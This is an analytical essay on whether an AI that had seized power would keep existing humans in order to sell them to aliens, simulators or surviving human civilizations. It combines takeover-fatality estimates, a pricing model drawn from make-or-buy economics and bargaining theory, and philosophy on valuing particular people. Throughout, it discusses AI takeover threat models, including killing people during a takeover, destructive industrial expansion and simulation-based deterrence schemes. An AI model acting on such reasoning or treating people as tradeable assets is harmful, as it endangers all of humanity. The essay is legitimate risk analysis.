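# Whether buyers who value humans would pay for existing humans or create substitutes

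## The proposal that an AI would keep humans in order to sell them

Writers on AI risk use "takeover" to mean an event in which AI systems that no human group controls seize effectively all power on Earth. Most of their work concerns the likelihood of a takeover and how to prevent it. A smaller body of work covers what would happen to people afterwards. It usually starts with an AI that neither hates nor values people and pursues some unrelated goal, and the stock example is making paperclips. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of such AIs, gives the standard answer in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argues that indifference would be enough to kill everyone. The AI could burn living things for energy. If it enclosed the Sun to collect the light, Earth would freeze. And people who had built one superintelligence might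 build a rival to it.

One reply is that, even if all of this is true of the AI, another powerful agent might want humans to live and own things that the AI wants. The AI would then have a reason to keep people without caring about them, because it could sell them. The AI is the seller, and a buyer is any agent with resources that would pay for humans to live. The goods are the existing humans, meaning the particular people alive when the AI takes over, whether the seller keeps their bodies or a record of their brains. The lowest price the seller would accept is the keeping cost, which is what it spends to keep them. A sale requires a buyer whose price ceiling, the most it would pay, is above the keeping cost.

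### Who might pay

Aliens are the easiest buyers to imagine. An AI spreading through space could meet another civilization and trade humans, or stored records of them, for matter or energy. But such a meeting may never happen. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) uses the economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, in which fast-expanding civilizations are rare and so young that their light has not yet reached Earth. On that model, an AI from Earth might meet one within hundreds of millions of years. The essay adds that the AI could have a reason to preserve humans even if no aliens exist, as long as it is unsure whether they do. Much of the essay, however, is about reputation, because an AI that destroyed its makers might look dangerous to aliens it later meets. Unlike the prospect of a sale, that would be a reason to spare humans even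 if no aliens wanted them.

A stranger kind of customer would be someone running a computer simulation that makes up the AI's whole world. They could watch how the AI treats people and reward it with resources outside the simulation. Rolf Nelson developed an early form of this idea in blog posts from October 2007 through *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), in which a simulator friendly to humanity would reward an AI for kindness and punish it for cruelty. In Nelson's toy calculation, an AI scores 1 if it seizes everything and 0.999 if it leaves people reasonable freedom. If seizing everything inside a simulation would earn it nothing, then a chance of just over one in a thousand that it is in one makes leaving people their freedom the better choice.

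The remaining candidate buyers are other humans. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into separate branches, and in some of them humanity may have built an AI that shares its aims. The survivors there might want to rescue people in branches where humanity failed to do this. Neither messages nor goods can pass between branches, so the survivors could only engage in acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do.

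In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) imagines a surviving civilization that runs many simulations of worlds in which an AI has just taken over. A young AI cannot tell these simulations from reality. If the simulated AI leaves its humans alone, the civilization gives it ten real planets. If it harms them, it can expect at most a server to run on. An AI that has really taken over, in a branch where humanity failed, and that wants as many paperclips as possible, does not know which situation it is in. By sparing Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a simulation. Sparing Earth is therefore the better choice if the probability *p* that it is in such a simulation satisfies 10*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above one in eleven. The people in the failed branch then live, and the survivors have paid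 for them by giving planets to a different AI, without anything passing between the two branches.

The simulation version of the proposal depends heavily on how the AI reasons. The AI has to commit to sparing people before it becomes capable of finding out whether it is in a simulation, since Matolcsi's simulators do not reward an AI that investigates first. Nelson had already noted that an AI might destroy the world before considering the idea, or might reason in a way that rules out simulations. Soares objects, in a passage that Matolcsi quotes, that there is no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans. Matolcsi answers that a civilization descended from humans has at least as good a reason as an unfriendly AI to simulate Earth on the eve of a takeover. This is a fair reply if the buyers are surviving humans, but a weak one if the simulators are of unknown origin,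 because the AI could only guess what they want. A sale to aliens whom the AI meets in space does not require this reasoning about simulations.

### What the seller would keep, and what it would cost

The seller could leave people on a habitable Earth, or move them into shelters and use the planet for something else. It could also scan people's brains in enough detail to run their minds on a computer later, as uploads, and let their bodies die. In *Message to Any Future AI*, an essay addressed to the AI, Alexey Turchin (2021) estimates that a space habitat for all of humanity, at ten tons of material per person, would need about 100 billion tons. This is less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available matter in the solar system. The information about people, he adds, would fit into a few milligrams of advanced storage.

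The larger loss to the AI would be time. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of the AI safety organization Redwood Research assumes an AI that wants to build up its industry as fast as possible, which by default might boil the oceans or take the planet apart. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably slow this expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay would probably reduce the resources that AIs could ultimately reach by well under one billionth. Sparing Earth would take a larger share than sheltering its people, though probably still under a billionth, and keeping people only as uploads might take closer to a trillionth.

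The figure for living bodies is consistent with one that Matolcsi takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Because the universe is expanding, each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, roughly one part in five billion of everything reachable. A month's delay would then lose about one part in 60 billion. The loss would be larger if expanding aliens were claiming territory in the meantime. Matolcsi's upper limit in that case is one part in 100 million for a year, or slightly under a billionth for a month. The figure of one trillionth for uploads seems less secure. In the comments under the essay, Greenblatt observes that scanning everybody also takes time and that the two delays seem comparable, which leaves little of the thousandfold gap between the figures for uploads and living bodies.

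At Ord's rate, a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy, which is a tiny fraction of the universe but still billions of stars. One commenter used this to argue against the hope that an AI might spare people out of slight concern, since an AI with a mild liking for humans could have a much stronger liking for whatever it could do with a galaxy. The objection is serious if the AI would get nothing in return for sparing people. If it can sell them, the loss sets a minimum price, because the buyer has to hand over more than the AI loses. Matolcsi accepts this, and thinks that people who want their friends and families to live could quite easily find one part in ten million of a surviving civilization's resources for such payments.

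An AI might also have to give up much more than these figures to keep humans alive. Greenblatt mentions two such cases. An impatient AI would lose far more than one part in a million by waiting a month. In a race among several AIs that cannot coordinate, any AI that paused to protect people would lose a substantial share to the others. Small payments would also do little to protect people during the takeover itself if killing them made victory more certain.

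Even a seller that could easily keep people alive might prefer to store scans of them instead. Another commenter under Greenblatt's essay argues that a young AI does not yet know who its customers are, and that scans suit the widest range of them. The AI can use scans to rebuild the people, and even the solar system, for a buyer who wants humans living as before, or offer them to a buyer who wants an untouched specimen. Greenblatt finds it surprising that the highest bidder would want something that people would consider about as bad as death, and expects much of the effort to keep humans alive to come from a wish to satisfy their preferences. He may be right about the best customer, but the commenter's guess about what an AI would do before it had met any customers seems stronger, because scans rule out so few sales.

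### From Turchin to Greenblatt

Turchin had already written a message to an AI with about forty arguments for sparing humanity. One was that the AI could keep some humans as an asset, either to trade information about them with alien AIs or to sell them to a benevolent one. Turchin also asked the AI, if it had to kill everyone, to do so reversibly by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them. Turchin estimated a chance of around 1% that the message would make an unsafe AI safer.

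In 2022 Soares argued against the more hopeful idea that an advanced AI would leave humanity a few stars because it was generally cooperative. Some theories of rational choice do recommend cooperating with agents one cannot communicate with, but Soares replied that an AI following such a theory would cooperate only where doing so got it more of what it wanted. To strike a bargain with the AI, humans would have to release it if, and only if, it would keep its word, and they cannot read its mind well enough to tell. Decision theory alone would therefore not save humans, and someone would have to pay the AI to spare them. Soares accepted that an AI might store brain scans in case it later met aliens who would buy them, but regarded this as relying on the compassion of strangers after humanity had lost everything else.

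The subject came up again in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* The alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that the AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. With so little at stake, Christiano argued, even tiny preferences about humanity would decide whether it killed them, and humans who survived elsewhere would gladly give up more than a billionth of a universe to save themselves. Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to alien trading partners. He kept the essay's answer because, in his experience, people who ask why an AI would kill them are not thinking about aliens who would pay to put them in a zoo.

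Greenblatt, writing in September 2025, gives outside payment a much larger part, counting it among the reasons people might survive, along with the AI's own slight concern for them. Greenblatt concedes that nearly all possible buyers may have better uses for their resources, but argues that a tiny fraction of them could be enough. In the comments, Greenblatt tentatively credits trade with about 60% of the case for expecting an AI to have some motive to keep people. Greenblatt also gives a 75% chance that trade would induce AIs to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping humans alive, provided that the AIs care about acausal trade and that nobody pays more for some other outcome. Both conditions are demanding, and the second excludes all rival bidders, though an AI that could trade across the whole universe might have many.

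Greenblatt's best-known estimates are that, after a takeover, about 50% of the people then living would die in expectation, and that the chance of human extinction is about 25%. Both figures cover all causes of death and all reasons for survival, so they can't be used to work out how likely a sale is. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 of the 25 percentage points of extinction risk, and the rest comes from killing during the takeover and from AIs that actively want people dead. Greenblatt later raised the chance that expansion kills most of humanity from about 25% to perhaps 35%. Greenblatt also counts people as dead if the AI uploads them without their consent and they would not accept this on reflection, or if nobody ever runs their upload, for example because no one buys it.

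Soares replied that the probability Greenblatt seemed to give to a sale was too high for such a specific outcome. Soares added that most ways of carrying out a sale would involve a step that most people would call death, and that copies might be sold several times or first woken billions of years later. Both accept that a sale could happen, but they disagree about how likely it is and whether someone who went through it would have survived.

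Their exchange leaves open whether the buyer wants the people now alive or only lives like theirs. Matolcsi would pay because "I don't want my friends and their children to be killed". The offer is ten planets if the AI leaves humans alive and free, but only two if it kills them and then runs them as uploads. A commenter under Soares's essay describes a different buyer, who sees nothing special in the people now alive. That buyer would make whatever it likes in its own universe, or ask the AI for something other than their survival. It could create substitutes, either new humans or human-like beings who flourish just as much, so a seller holding eight billion people would have little to offer it.

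## What a buyer would pay when a substitute can be made

How much the seller could charge depends on what the buyer could get without buying from the seller. Neither Matolcsi nor Greenblatt gives a formula for this, so this report uses its own simple model, built from textbook economics.

Let *Vo* be the value the buyer places on the existing humans being alive, and *Vs* the value it places on a population of substitutes who flourish just as much. The difference, *Vo* − *Vs*, is the identity premium. Making the substitutes costs *C*, and the seller asks a price *P* for the existing humans. Suppose *Vo* is 100, *Vs* is 90 and *C* is 5. This buyer somewhat prefers the existing humans, but can make substitutes for far less than it thinks the substitutes are worth.

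### A buyer who wants one human population

Some buyers might want humanity to exist somewhere but have no use for a second population. For such a buyer, all the quantities can be in units of resources, so that a *Vo* of 100 means it would give up 100 units, if it had to, for the existing humans to live. It has three choices. Doing nothing gains it zero, making substitutes gains it *Vs* − *C*, and buying the existing humans gains it *Vo* − *P*. It will buy only if buying is at least as good as the better of the other two:

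*Vo* − *P* ≥ max(0, *Vs* − *C*)

If substitutes are worth making, so that *Vs* is at least *C*, this rearranges to:

*P* ≤ *C* + (*Vo* − *Vs*)

The most the buyer would pay is the cost of making substitutes plus the identity premium, which here is 5 + 10 = 15. At that price, the buyer gains 85 whether it buys the existing humans or makes substitutes. It would not pay 16, even though it values the existing humans at 100, because it can spend 5 to make substitutes that it values at 90.

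Business schools teach the same calculation for setting prices. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Pricing Economic Value to the Customer*, a company sells a server that does the work of two of its rival's servers. The rival charges $6,800 for two, and running one machine instead of two saves the customer another $6,000 in labor, electricity and software, so the customer should pay at most $12,800. The rival's price corresponds to *C*, and the $6,000 to the identity premium. Hinterhuber and Snelgrove, writing about business markets, define the second part as the subjective value of whatever makes a product different. That definition fits the identity premium well, because a buyer could care which people it gets even if no test could tell them from substitutes.

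### A buyer who always wants more

A total utilitarian, who wants the universe to contain as much wellbeing as possible, would welcome a second flourishing population as much as the first, and a millionth as much as the second. Such a buyer runs out of resources before it runs out of uses for them. Whatever it pays for the existing humans, it can no longer spend on substitutes, so it has to compare the value it gets per unit spent. Substitutes give it *Vs*/*C*, or 18, and the existing humans give it *Vo*/*P*. It will buy if *Vo*/*P* is at least *Vs*/*C*, which makes the ceiling:

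*P* ≤ *C* × *Vo*/*Vs*

With the same numbers, the most the buyer would pay for the existing humans is 5 × 100/90, or about 5.6. A buyer with 100 units to spend can make twenty populations of substitutes, worth 1,800 to it. If it pays 15 for the existing humans, it can make only seventeen populations of substitutes, and the total value falls to 1,630. If it pays 5, it can make nineteen, and the total rises to 1,810.

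Introductory economics courses teach that a shopper should pay twice as much for something only if it gives twice as much utility (Ulearngo, *A Rule For Maximizing Utility*). This buyer values the existing humans a ninth more than substitutes, so by the same rule it will pay a ninth more for them.

The same premium of 10 therefore adds 10 to one buyer's ceiling and only about 0.6 to the other's, because the two buyers have different alternative uses for their resources. A unit of resources is worth one unit of value to the buyer who wants one population. The buyer who always wants more can turn each unit into 18 units of value by making substitutes, so it will give up only 10/18 of a unit for a premium of 10. This buyer will give up less for particular people as it gets better at making good lives.

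A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes a similar point about fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and has no taste for variety, would buy only peaches rather than spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. The commenter was discussing an AI that cares slightly about humans, but the argument applies equally well to a buyer. It also shows that the seller may face tougher competition than substitutes. If the buyer could make some other kind of mind that gave it 50 units of value per unit spent, the most it would pay for the existing humans would be 100/50, or 2.

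In the model, the twentieth population is worth as much to this buyer as the first. Ordinary shoppers usually gain less from each further purchase of the same thing. Saylor Academy's *Rules for Maximizing Utility* describes a shopper, José, who starts with movies because the first one gives him 2.5 units of utility per dollar, against 1.6 for the first T-shirt. By the sixth movie, the figure has dropped to 1.6, so a T-shirt is an equally good purchase. The same might happen to a buyer of humans. Suppose it has made so many substitutes that another flourishing population is worth only 10 to it, but it still places a premium of 10 on the existing humans. *Vo* is then 20 and *Vs* is 10, so the most it would pay is twice the cost of making substitutes. A very rich buyer could therefore be willing to pay more than the formula suggests, provided that its attachment to the existing humans does not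 fade as well.

### Perfect substitutes and worthless ones

The ceilings change as follows when *Vo* stays at 100, *C* stays at 5, and only the value of substitutes varies.

| Value of substitutes | Ceiling if the buyer wants one population | Ceiling if the buyer always wants more |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 90 | 15 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 55 | 10 |
| 10 | 95 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | formula does not apply |

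If substitutes are as good as the existing humans, neither buyer will pay more for the existing humans than it costs to make the substitutes. How much the buyer values human life then has no effect on the price. A buyer that valued both populations at a million would still pay at most 5.

If substitutes are worth nothing to a buyer who wants one population, it would lose 5 by making them, so its best alternative is to do nothing. It will pay up to 100, the full value it places on the existing humans. Adding *C* to the premium would give 105, more than the existing humans are worth to it, which is why the original inequality includes the zero.

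The formula would require dividing by zero for the buyer who always wants more. In the model, the only other use for its resources was making substitutes, which no longer give it anything, so it would pay everything it had. A real buyer would almost certainly have some other use for its resources, and the best of these would limit how much it would pay.

### When a sale is possible

A sale is possible whenever the seller's keeping cost is below the buyer's ceiling. If keeping the existing humans costs the seller 10, only the buyer who wants one population and values the existing humans more than substitutes has a high enough ceiling. If it costs 3, even a buyer with no identity premium might buy, because its ceiling is 5 and any price between 3 and 5 is cheaper than making humans itself. Greenblatt's figure of under a billionth of the seller's resources suggests that the keeping cost is small,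 but it must also be smaller than *C*, which might be tiny too.

The condition also holds in Matolcsi's simulation scheme, where the payment and the loss happen in different worlds. If surviving civilizations run *N* simulations for every real takeover, and pay *q* planets in each one where the AI spares its humans, then sparing them is worthwhile for the AI if *Nq* is more than 1. But *Nq* is also the number of planets the survivors pay for each real Earth they save, so running more simulations cannot bring the price below one planet.

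In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi calls this a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who could have filled the planets with good lives. In the model, this buyer has no identity premium and can make a substitute for Earth's population with at most one planet, so the most it would pay is below the seller's minimum. Matolcsi's attachment to friends and their children is a large identity premium, but the utilitarian part of Matolcsi's "inner moral parliament" has no interest in the deal.

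Soares guesses that a single large universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones. If so, the survivors would have even more reason to keep their planets. Matolcsi replies that anyone who wants to save Earth could pay out of their own share. This seems right about the most a buyer would pay, because a sale needs only one buyer willing to pay enough, whatever the rest of its civilization would prefer.

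### Making humans or buying them

A buyer with no identity premium faces what economists call the make-or-buy decision, as a firm does when it needs a component. *Make, Buy, or Cooperate?* (Gibbons 2008) traces the economic theory of the firm to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist only where they do better than markets could.

The *C* in the model must include only what the buyer would save by not making substitutes. A civilization that already knows how to make humans cannot count what it once spent learning how. Firms can easily get this kind of cost wrong. In LibreTexts' *Evaluate and Determine Whether to Make or Buy a Component*, a maker of insulated mugs calculates that each lid costs it $2.19 to make, and a supplier offers lids at $1.75. But 51 cents of the $2.19 is overhead that the firm would pay either way. Making a lid therefore costs only $1.68, and the firm saves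 $8,400 on 120,000 lids by making them itself.

The seller's cost advantage may not last. *Make–or–Buy Decisions* gives the example of a firm that can buy a part for $15, or spend $250,000 on equipment and then make the part for $10. Making is cheaper if the firm needs more than 50,000 parts. If the firm already has the capacity, it doesn't have to spend the $250,000, so making is cheaper at any quantity.

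For a buyer of humans, the counterpart of the equipment is a specification, meaning enough information to make a human. Aliens who had never met a human might find this very expensive to work out, while the seller has billions of examples. Suppose that 4 of the 5 units in *C* pay for the specification, and 1 pays for making a population from it. Aliens with no identity premium would pay up to 5 for a first population if they could learn the specification from it. They could then make more populations for 1 unit each, so they would pay no more than 1 for another. If they already had the specification from elsewhere, they would pay at most 1 even for the first population, and a seller with a keeping cost of 3 could not sell to them. A surviving human civilization would already have the specification, so it would be unlikely to buy from a seller whose only advantage is cost.

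Cheaper substitutes affect the two kinds of buyer differently, even when both have an identity premium of 10. When the cost of a substitute, *C*, falls from 5 to 1, the most that the buyer who wants one population would pay falls from 15 to 11, which still includes the full premium. The most that the buyer who always wants more would pay falls from 5.6 to 1.1, because each unit of resources now makes five times as many good lives and this buyer weighs the premium against all of them.

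A buyer might make something itself to avoid depending on a supplier, as well as to save money. Williamson (2009) argues in *Transaction Cost Economics* that buying on the market usually works well for generic goods. In his account, producing within the firm becomes more attractive as buyer and supplier come to depend on each other, because no complex contract covers everything and either side may stop cooperating when the stakes are high. A buyer who collected a set of brain scans in one exchange would face little of this risk. A buyer who paid the seller to leave people free on Earth for a billion years, as Matolcsi proposes, would depend on the seller the whole time, and should be willing to pay less because of the risk.

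A firm can escape a troublesome supplier by making the part itself, but a buyer who wants these particular people cannot make them. The buyer could instead take custody of them or their scans. Gibbons describes a similar remedy for a can plant that supplies Pepsi and could threaten to sell to Coca-Cola. Pepsi could end the threat by buying the plant, but it would then be free to break its promises to the people running the plant. Likewise, an AI that handed over its humans before being paid would have nothing left to bargain with.

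### Where the price would settle

The ceiling is only the most the buyer would pay. MIT OpenCourseWare warns against charging the full ceiling. In its example, the server company gives up half of the $6,000 advantage and asks for $9,800. Rival sellers could also push the price below the ceiling. With a single seller and a single buyer, the price depends on how they bargain.

A bargainer's outside option is what it could get by walking away. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) analyzes a game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and both lose from delay. If the players are equally patient and the offers come quickly, they split the sum about equally. An outside option worth less than a player's share doesn't change the split, because the threat to use it is not credible. If it is worth more, the player who has it gets exactly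 that amount, and the other player gets the rest.

In the sale of humans, this means that good substitutes lower the price but, surprisingly, let the seller charge the full ceiling. Suppose that the keeping cost is 1 and the buyer wants one population, so that a sale creates a gain of 99 for the two sides to divide. If substitutes are worthless to the buyer, it has no outside option, so the two sides split the gain and the price is about 50, half of the ceiling. If substitutes are worth 90, the buyer could gain 85 by making them, which is far more than half of 99. The buyer therefore gets 85 and the seller gets 14, at a price of 15. This price is more than two-thirds lower, but it is the most the buyer would pay when it can make such good substitutes, so the seller collects the whole identity premium.

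Under a more conventional rule, the two sides would split only what the sale adds to the buyer's outside option. That gain is 14, and splitting it gives a price of 8. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the two rules in an experiment and found that the one in which weak outside options don't affect the price performed well against the conventional one.

A second buyer may help the seller less than one would expect. Abreu and Manea's *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* models a seller facing two buyers who value the good differently. The principle predicts a price equal to the lower valuation or half the higher one, whichever is greater. If one buyer would pay up to 100 for the existing humans and the other only 5, because it is just as willing to make substitutes, the predicted price is 50, the same as it would be without the second buyer. But Abreu and Manea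 also find that other outcomes are consistent with rational play, with prices anywhere from 50 to 100 in this example and sometimes a delay that reduces the gains from trade.

These results apply best to an AI that can meet aliens and haggle with them. In acausal trade, neither side can make the other an offer, so each would have to predict what price the other would settle on. The ceiling and the keeping cost still limit which prices could work, but the bargaining models do not show which of those prices the two sides would choose.

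## Valuing people and valuing the good lives they contain

In the model, the identity premium is a number that would depend heavily on the buyer's ethical views. A total utilitarian would have no premium. Many philosophers think utilitarians overlook something about individual people, but they disagree about what. Only some of their views would lead a buyer to pay more for the existing humans than for substitutes.

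### People as containers of wellbeing

Peter Singer, a utilitarian himself, wrote that the total version of the theory treats sentient beings as if they were "receptacles of something valuable". On this view, it does not matter if a receptacle breaks, provided that its contents can be moved to another without spilling. Tom Regan and other critics have used the image to argue against utilitarianism.

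Richard Yetter Chappell accepts in *Value Receptacles* (2015) that the description fits the classical form of the theory. Classical utilitarians think that death is bad only because fewer good experiences follow it, so they would say the world improved if someone died young and a slightly happier person took their place. For a buyer who thinks this way, existing humans' value (*Vo*) equals that of equally happy substitutes (*Vs*), and the price ceiling is the cost of making the substitutes. If the substitutes were slightly happier, worth 101 against 100, and cost 5 to make, a buyer who wanted only one human population would pay at most 4 for the existing humans.

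Chappell defends utilitarianism by amending it. One amendment counts death as bad in itself when it cuts short someone's plans and projects. This does create an identity premium. Suppose a population's wellbeing has a value of 90, and cutting short everyone's plans has a value of −10. Saving the existing humans is then worth 100, while making substitutes is worth 90. These are the figures from the earlier example, so the ceilings are the same.

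However, this premium depends on the seller having left people with plans they can still carry out. An AI that closes every business and university, scans everyone and lets their bodies die has already thwarted most of their plans. A buyer who woke them a million years later could not restore their careers, even if it could give them long and happy lives. The premium would also be small for newborns, who have no projects yet.

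A second amendment changes the reason happiness matters. A utilitarian could want pleasure to exist and regard people as the places where it happens, or could want people to be happy because happiness is good for them. Chappell prefers the second view and finds the first perverse. But happiness would be good for the substitutes too, so this amendment leaves *Vo* and *Vs* equal.

### Whether regret raises the price

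Chappell's main reply is to the charge that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. If Connie can save only one of two poisoned people and is completely indifferent about which, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens, she seems to be making a moral mistake. Chappell argues that Connie has a single desire, for as much total welfare as possible, and sees the two people only as means of satisfying it. A better utilitarian would have a separate desire for each person's welfare, and so would feel torn and regret the death of whoever they didn't save. A benefit to one person can outweigh a loss to another without cancelling that loss, whereas spending $5 to gain $10 leaves nothing to regret.

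This is a good answer to the charge of disrespect, but it does little to help the seller. Suppose that substitutes cost 5 and the seller asks 6 for an equally happy population of existing humans. The improved Connie gives both populations equal weight and has other good uses for the extra unit, so she makes the substitutes and mourns the people who die. Chappell allows for this, since someone can be torn between two equal values even when the slightest inducement would settle the choice.

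If the buyer lets the existing humans die, it can regret this for their sake, but if it buys them instead of making substitutes, nobody has missed out. Chappell describes this difference as non-quantitative, and leaves open whether we should prefer benefiting actual people to creating happier new ones. A utilitarian would need a further reason for preferring actual people in order to justify paying a premium for the existing humans.

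The reply may also describe an attitude that ordinary utilitarians already have. In *Constitutive Instrumentality* (2018), Chappell quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar's suspicion that the single-minded utilitarian is a straw man. Lazar reasons that total wellbeing is the wellbeing of all individuals combined, so anyone who values the total for its own sake also values theirs. Whether or not Lazar is right, a buyer with a separate desire for each person's wellbeing can still add those desires up. In *Separate people have independent value* (2025), Chappell argues that respecting people as separate means regarding five deaths by torture as five times as bad as one. A buyer who adds up lives this way will still compare what it gets for its resources, and will count substitutes as much as existing people.

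Chappell also suggests, as an optional view, that two lives might be only roughly equal in value, so that adding a dollar to one side does not settle which to save. This could affect the price slightly. A buyer who held this view might pay 6 for the existing humans when substitutes cost 5, without making a mistake. But it could also refuse them at 4 without making a mistake, so the seller could not rely on getting the higher price.

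### Cohen's bias toward what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen's view supports a premium more directly. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias toward keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. On this view, someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one values the first statue only for the beauty it contains.

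Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value in it. One can value it as the particular valuable thing it is (particular value) or because of its special relation to oneself (personal value). A museum visitor can value a statue in the first way, while the sculptor's daughter might value it in both. Cohen also thought we should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything, although this gives a buyer no obvious reason to spend anything.

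In a review of Cohen's collected essays, Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, puts the bias into a formula. Let *x* be the value that resides in the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra value that the existing thing has as a particular. One should replace it only if:

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

If the substitutes flourish just as much as the existing humans, *y* equals *x*, and Δ(*x*) is the identity premium. If each population's lives are worth 90 and Δ(*x*) is 10, *Vo* is 100 and *Vs* is 90. If the buyer could make substitutes worth more than 100, it should do so rather than pay for the existing humans, unless the seller's price was low enough to make up the difference.

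Cohen did not say how large the extra value is. In a passage quoted in *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), he asks readers not to expect an account of how much weight the conservative truth should have against others. He did call conservatism an expensive taste, because people who have it give up value to keep valuable things. A seller would therefore know that a buyer who agreed with Cohen would pay extra, but not whether that meant a tenth more or ten times more.

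Such a buyer would at least have a reason to pay, not just a reason to avoid killing anyone itself. Bader notes that Cohen's principle in some cases requires people to preserve a thing, not just leave it alone. However, Bader doubts that extra value is the right way to explain why people are not replaceable, and thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status that others must respect. This difference matters a great deal in a sale because the seller would be the one destroying the humans, so a buyer whose only duty was to respect them could fulfill it without giving up any planets.

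Bader also argues that the substitutes, once they exist, are particular valuable things too, with the same claim to extra value. The buyer would therefore value them at 90 before making them and at 100 afterwards. Once it had made them, a buyer who wanted only one human population would have no reason to exchange them for the existing humans, so a seller would need to reach this buyer earlier. If the buyer foresaw the change and counted the extra 10 in advance, *Vs* would be 100 from the start and the premium would disappear. Cohen could answer that the buyer should not count value in advance if that value depends on its own choice. But the buyer would then regret the replacement before it happened and not afterwards, which Bader regards as inconsistent.

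### What a distant alien could value

Aliens who had never encountered humans could not value them personally, but they could value them as particulars. This requires no relationship, only the belief that human beings are valuable and that these humans exist.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares Cohen's position with a more demanding one from Samuel Scheffler, who argues that we have reason to preserve the valuable things that we ourselves value. On Scheffler's account, valuing something involves attachment, and attachment requires acquaintance. This explains why nobody can be attached to a substitute that does not exist yet. But it also means that aliens who know of humanity only from the seller's description have no reason of this kind to save it. The seller's case is even weaker in an acausal trade, because the buyer only predicts that the people exist and never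 meets them.

Nebel thinks that Scheffler's account is too narrow, because we would have reason to prevent the destruction of planets and wildernesses that no human has ever visited, even if more beautiful ones would replace them. Nebel proposes that some things, people above all, are worth caring about for their own sakes, and that we have reason to preserve them when and because this is good for them. A stranger can have this reason as easily as a friend. It strongly favors existing humans, because Nebel accepts the view, common among philosophers, that coming into existence cannot be better for a person than never existing. Concern for people's own good therefore gives no reason to create anyone, and *Vs* would be zero for a buyer who cared about nothing else.

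The two accounts also differ over people whose bodies have died and of whom only brain scans remain. Nebel points out that Cohen's principle protects things that exist but does not cover recovering things that are gone. If someone found a forged copy of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, the principle would favor keeping the forgery over replacing it with the original. If the scanned people no longer exist, a buyer who followed Cohen would have a reason to preserve their scans as valuable objects, but no reason to wake the people. Nebel's principle could support waking them if this was good for them and the people who woke were the same people who had been scanned.

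Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that those who judge acts by their consequences can explain many of Cohen's examples differently, by treating historical significance as valuable for its own sake. An alien could value the existing humans as the people who built the seller, or as the last ones born on Earth before the takeover. Substitutes would lack that history, however happy they were. Such an alien would pay more for existing humans than for substitutes, but might want only a few hundred of them and might prefer to leave them in storage.

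A conservative alien might also object to paying with planets. If untouched planets are valuable as particulars, giving ten of them to an AI that will turn them into paperclips destroys ten valuable things to preserve one population. The alien would therefore be willing to offer less, though it could pay in energy or barren rock instead.

### The charge of status quo bias

Coca-Cola replaced its drink with New Coke in 1985 after the new version did much better in blind taste tests, but customers objected because they did not want to lose the old one. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses this episode to introduce status quo bias, a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the existing one. Many economists and philosophers assume the bias is irrational.

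Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu suspected that Cohen's conservatism was an instance of status quo bias. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* argues this more forcefully. Psychologists have shown that people favor the status quo, so we would expect people to find Cohen's principle intuitive even if it were false, which is a reason to trust the intuition less. If the charge is right, a buyer's identity premium might not survive careful reflection, and an advanced civilization might have trained itself out of such attachments long ago.

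Nebel agrees that Cohen's view exhibits the bias, but denies that this makes it irrational. Suppose a genie offered to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without expense or disruption. Most people would say that current practice is no reason to keep driving on the left. Nebel argues that the loss of a person or a great painting is different if Cohen is right that existing valuable things deserve preservation, because the preference for keeping them then responds to a real reason, though one that exists only when the thing does. Nebel adds that people who think all reasons come from preferences cannot easily condemn the bias either, since someone could know every relevant fact and still have it.

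This shows that the psychological evidence cannot settle the matter alone, because people would favor existing things whether or not they had good reason to. Nebel acknowledges that it does not prove Cohen right. The charge also seems weaker for the sale of humans than for Cohen's own examples. If a buyer does nothing, it keeps all its resources and the humans die, so paying for them departs from its status quo. Inertia and the common tendency to judge harmful omissions less severely than harmful acts would make a buyer less likely to pay, so habit would be a poor explanation if a buyer did offer a premium.

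*Against Conservatism About Value* also poses a dilemma about when the loss from replacing someone occurs. If it occurs only at the moment of replacement, it has a fixed size, say 1,000 units. A parent should then accept replacing their child with one who would be happier by 1,500 units, which few conservatives would want. The loss could instead continue for as long as the original person would have lived. Replacing a barely happy immortal with someone slightly happier, and doing so again every century, would then eventually produce a kind of utopia, yet each replacement would count as a change for the worse.

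Replies in the comments partly weaken both. One points out that conservatives can be moderates, who object to replacing people for marginal gains but not for very large ones. Another argues that an immortal's whole life may contain more happiness than any of the short lives that replace it. The choice between the two versions could affect the price enormously. If the loss is fixed, so is the premium, and a buyer could overcome it by making better substitutes. If the loss accumulates with time, the premium grows with the length of the life at stake, and uploads might live for billions of years.

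### Making people happy and making happy people

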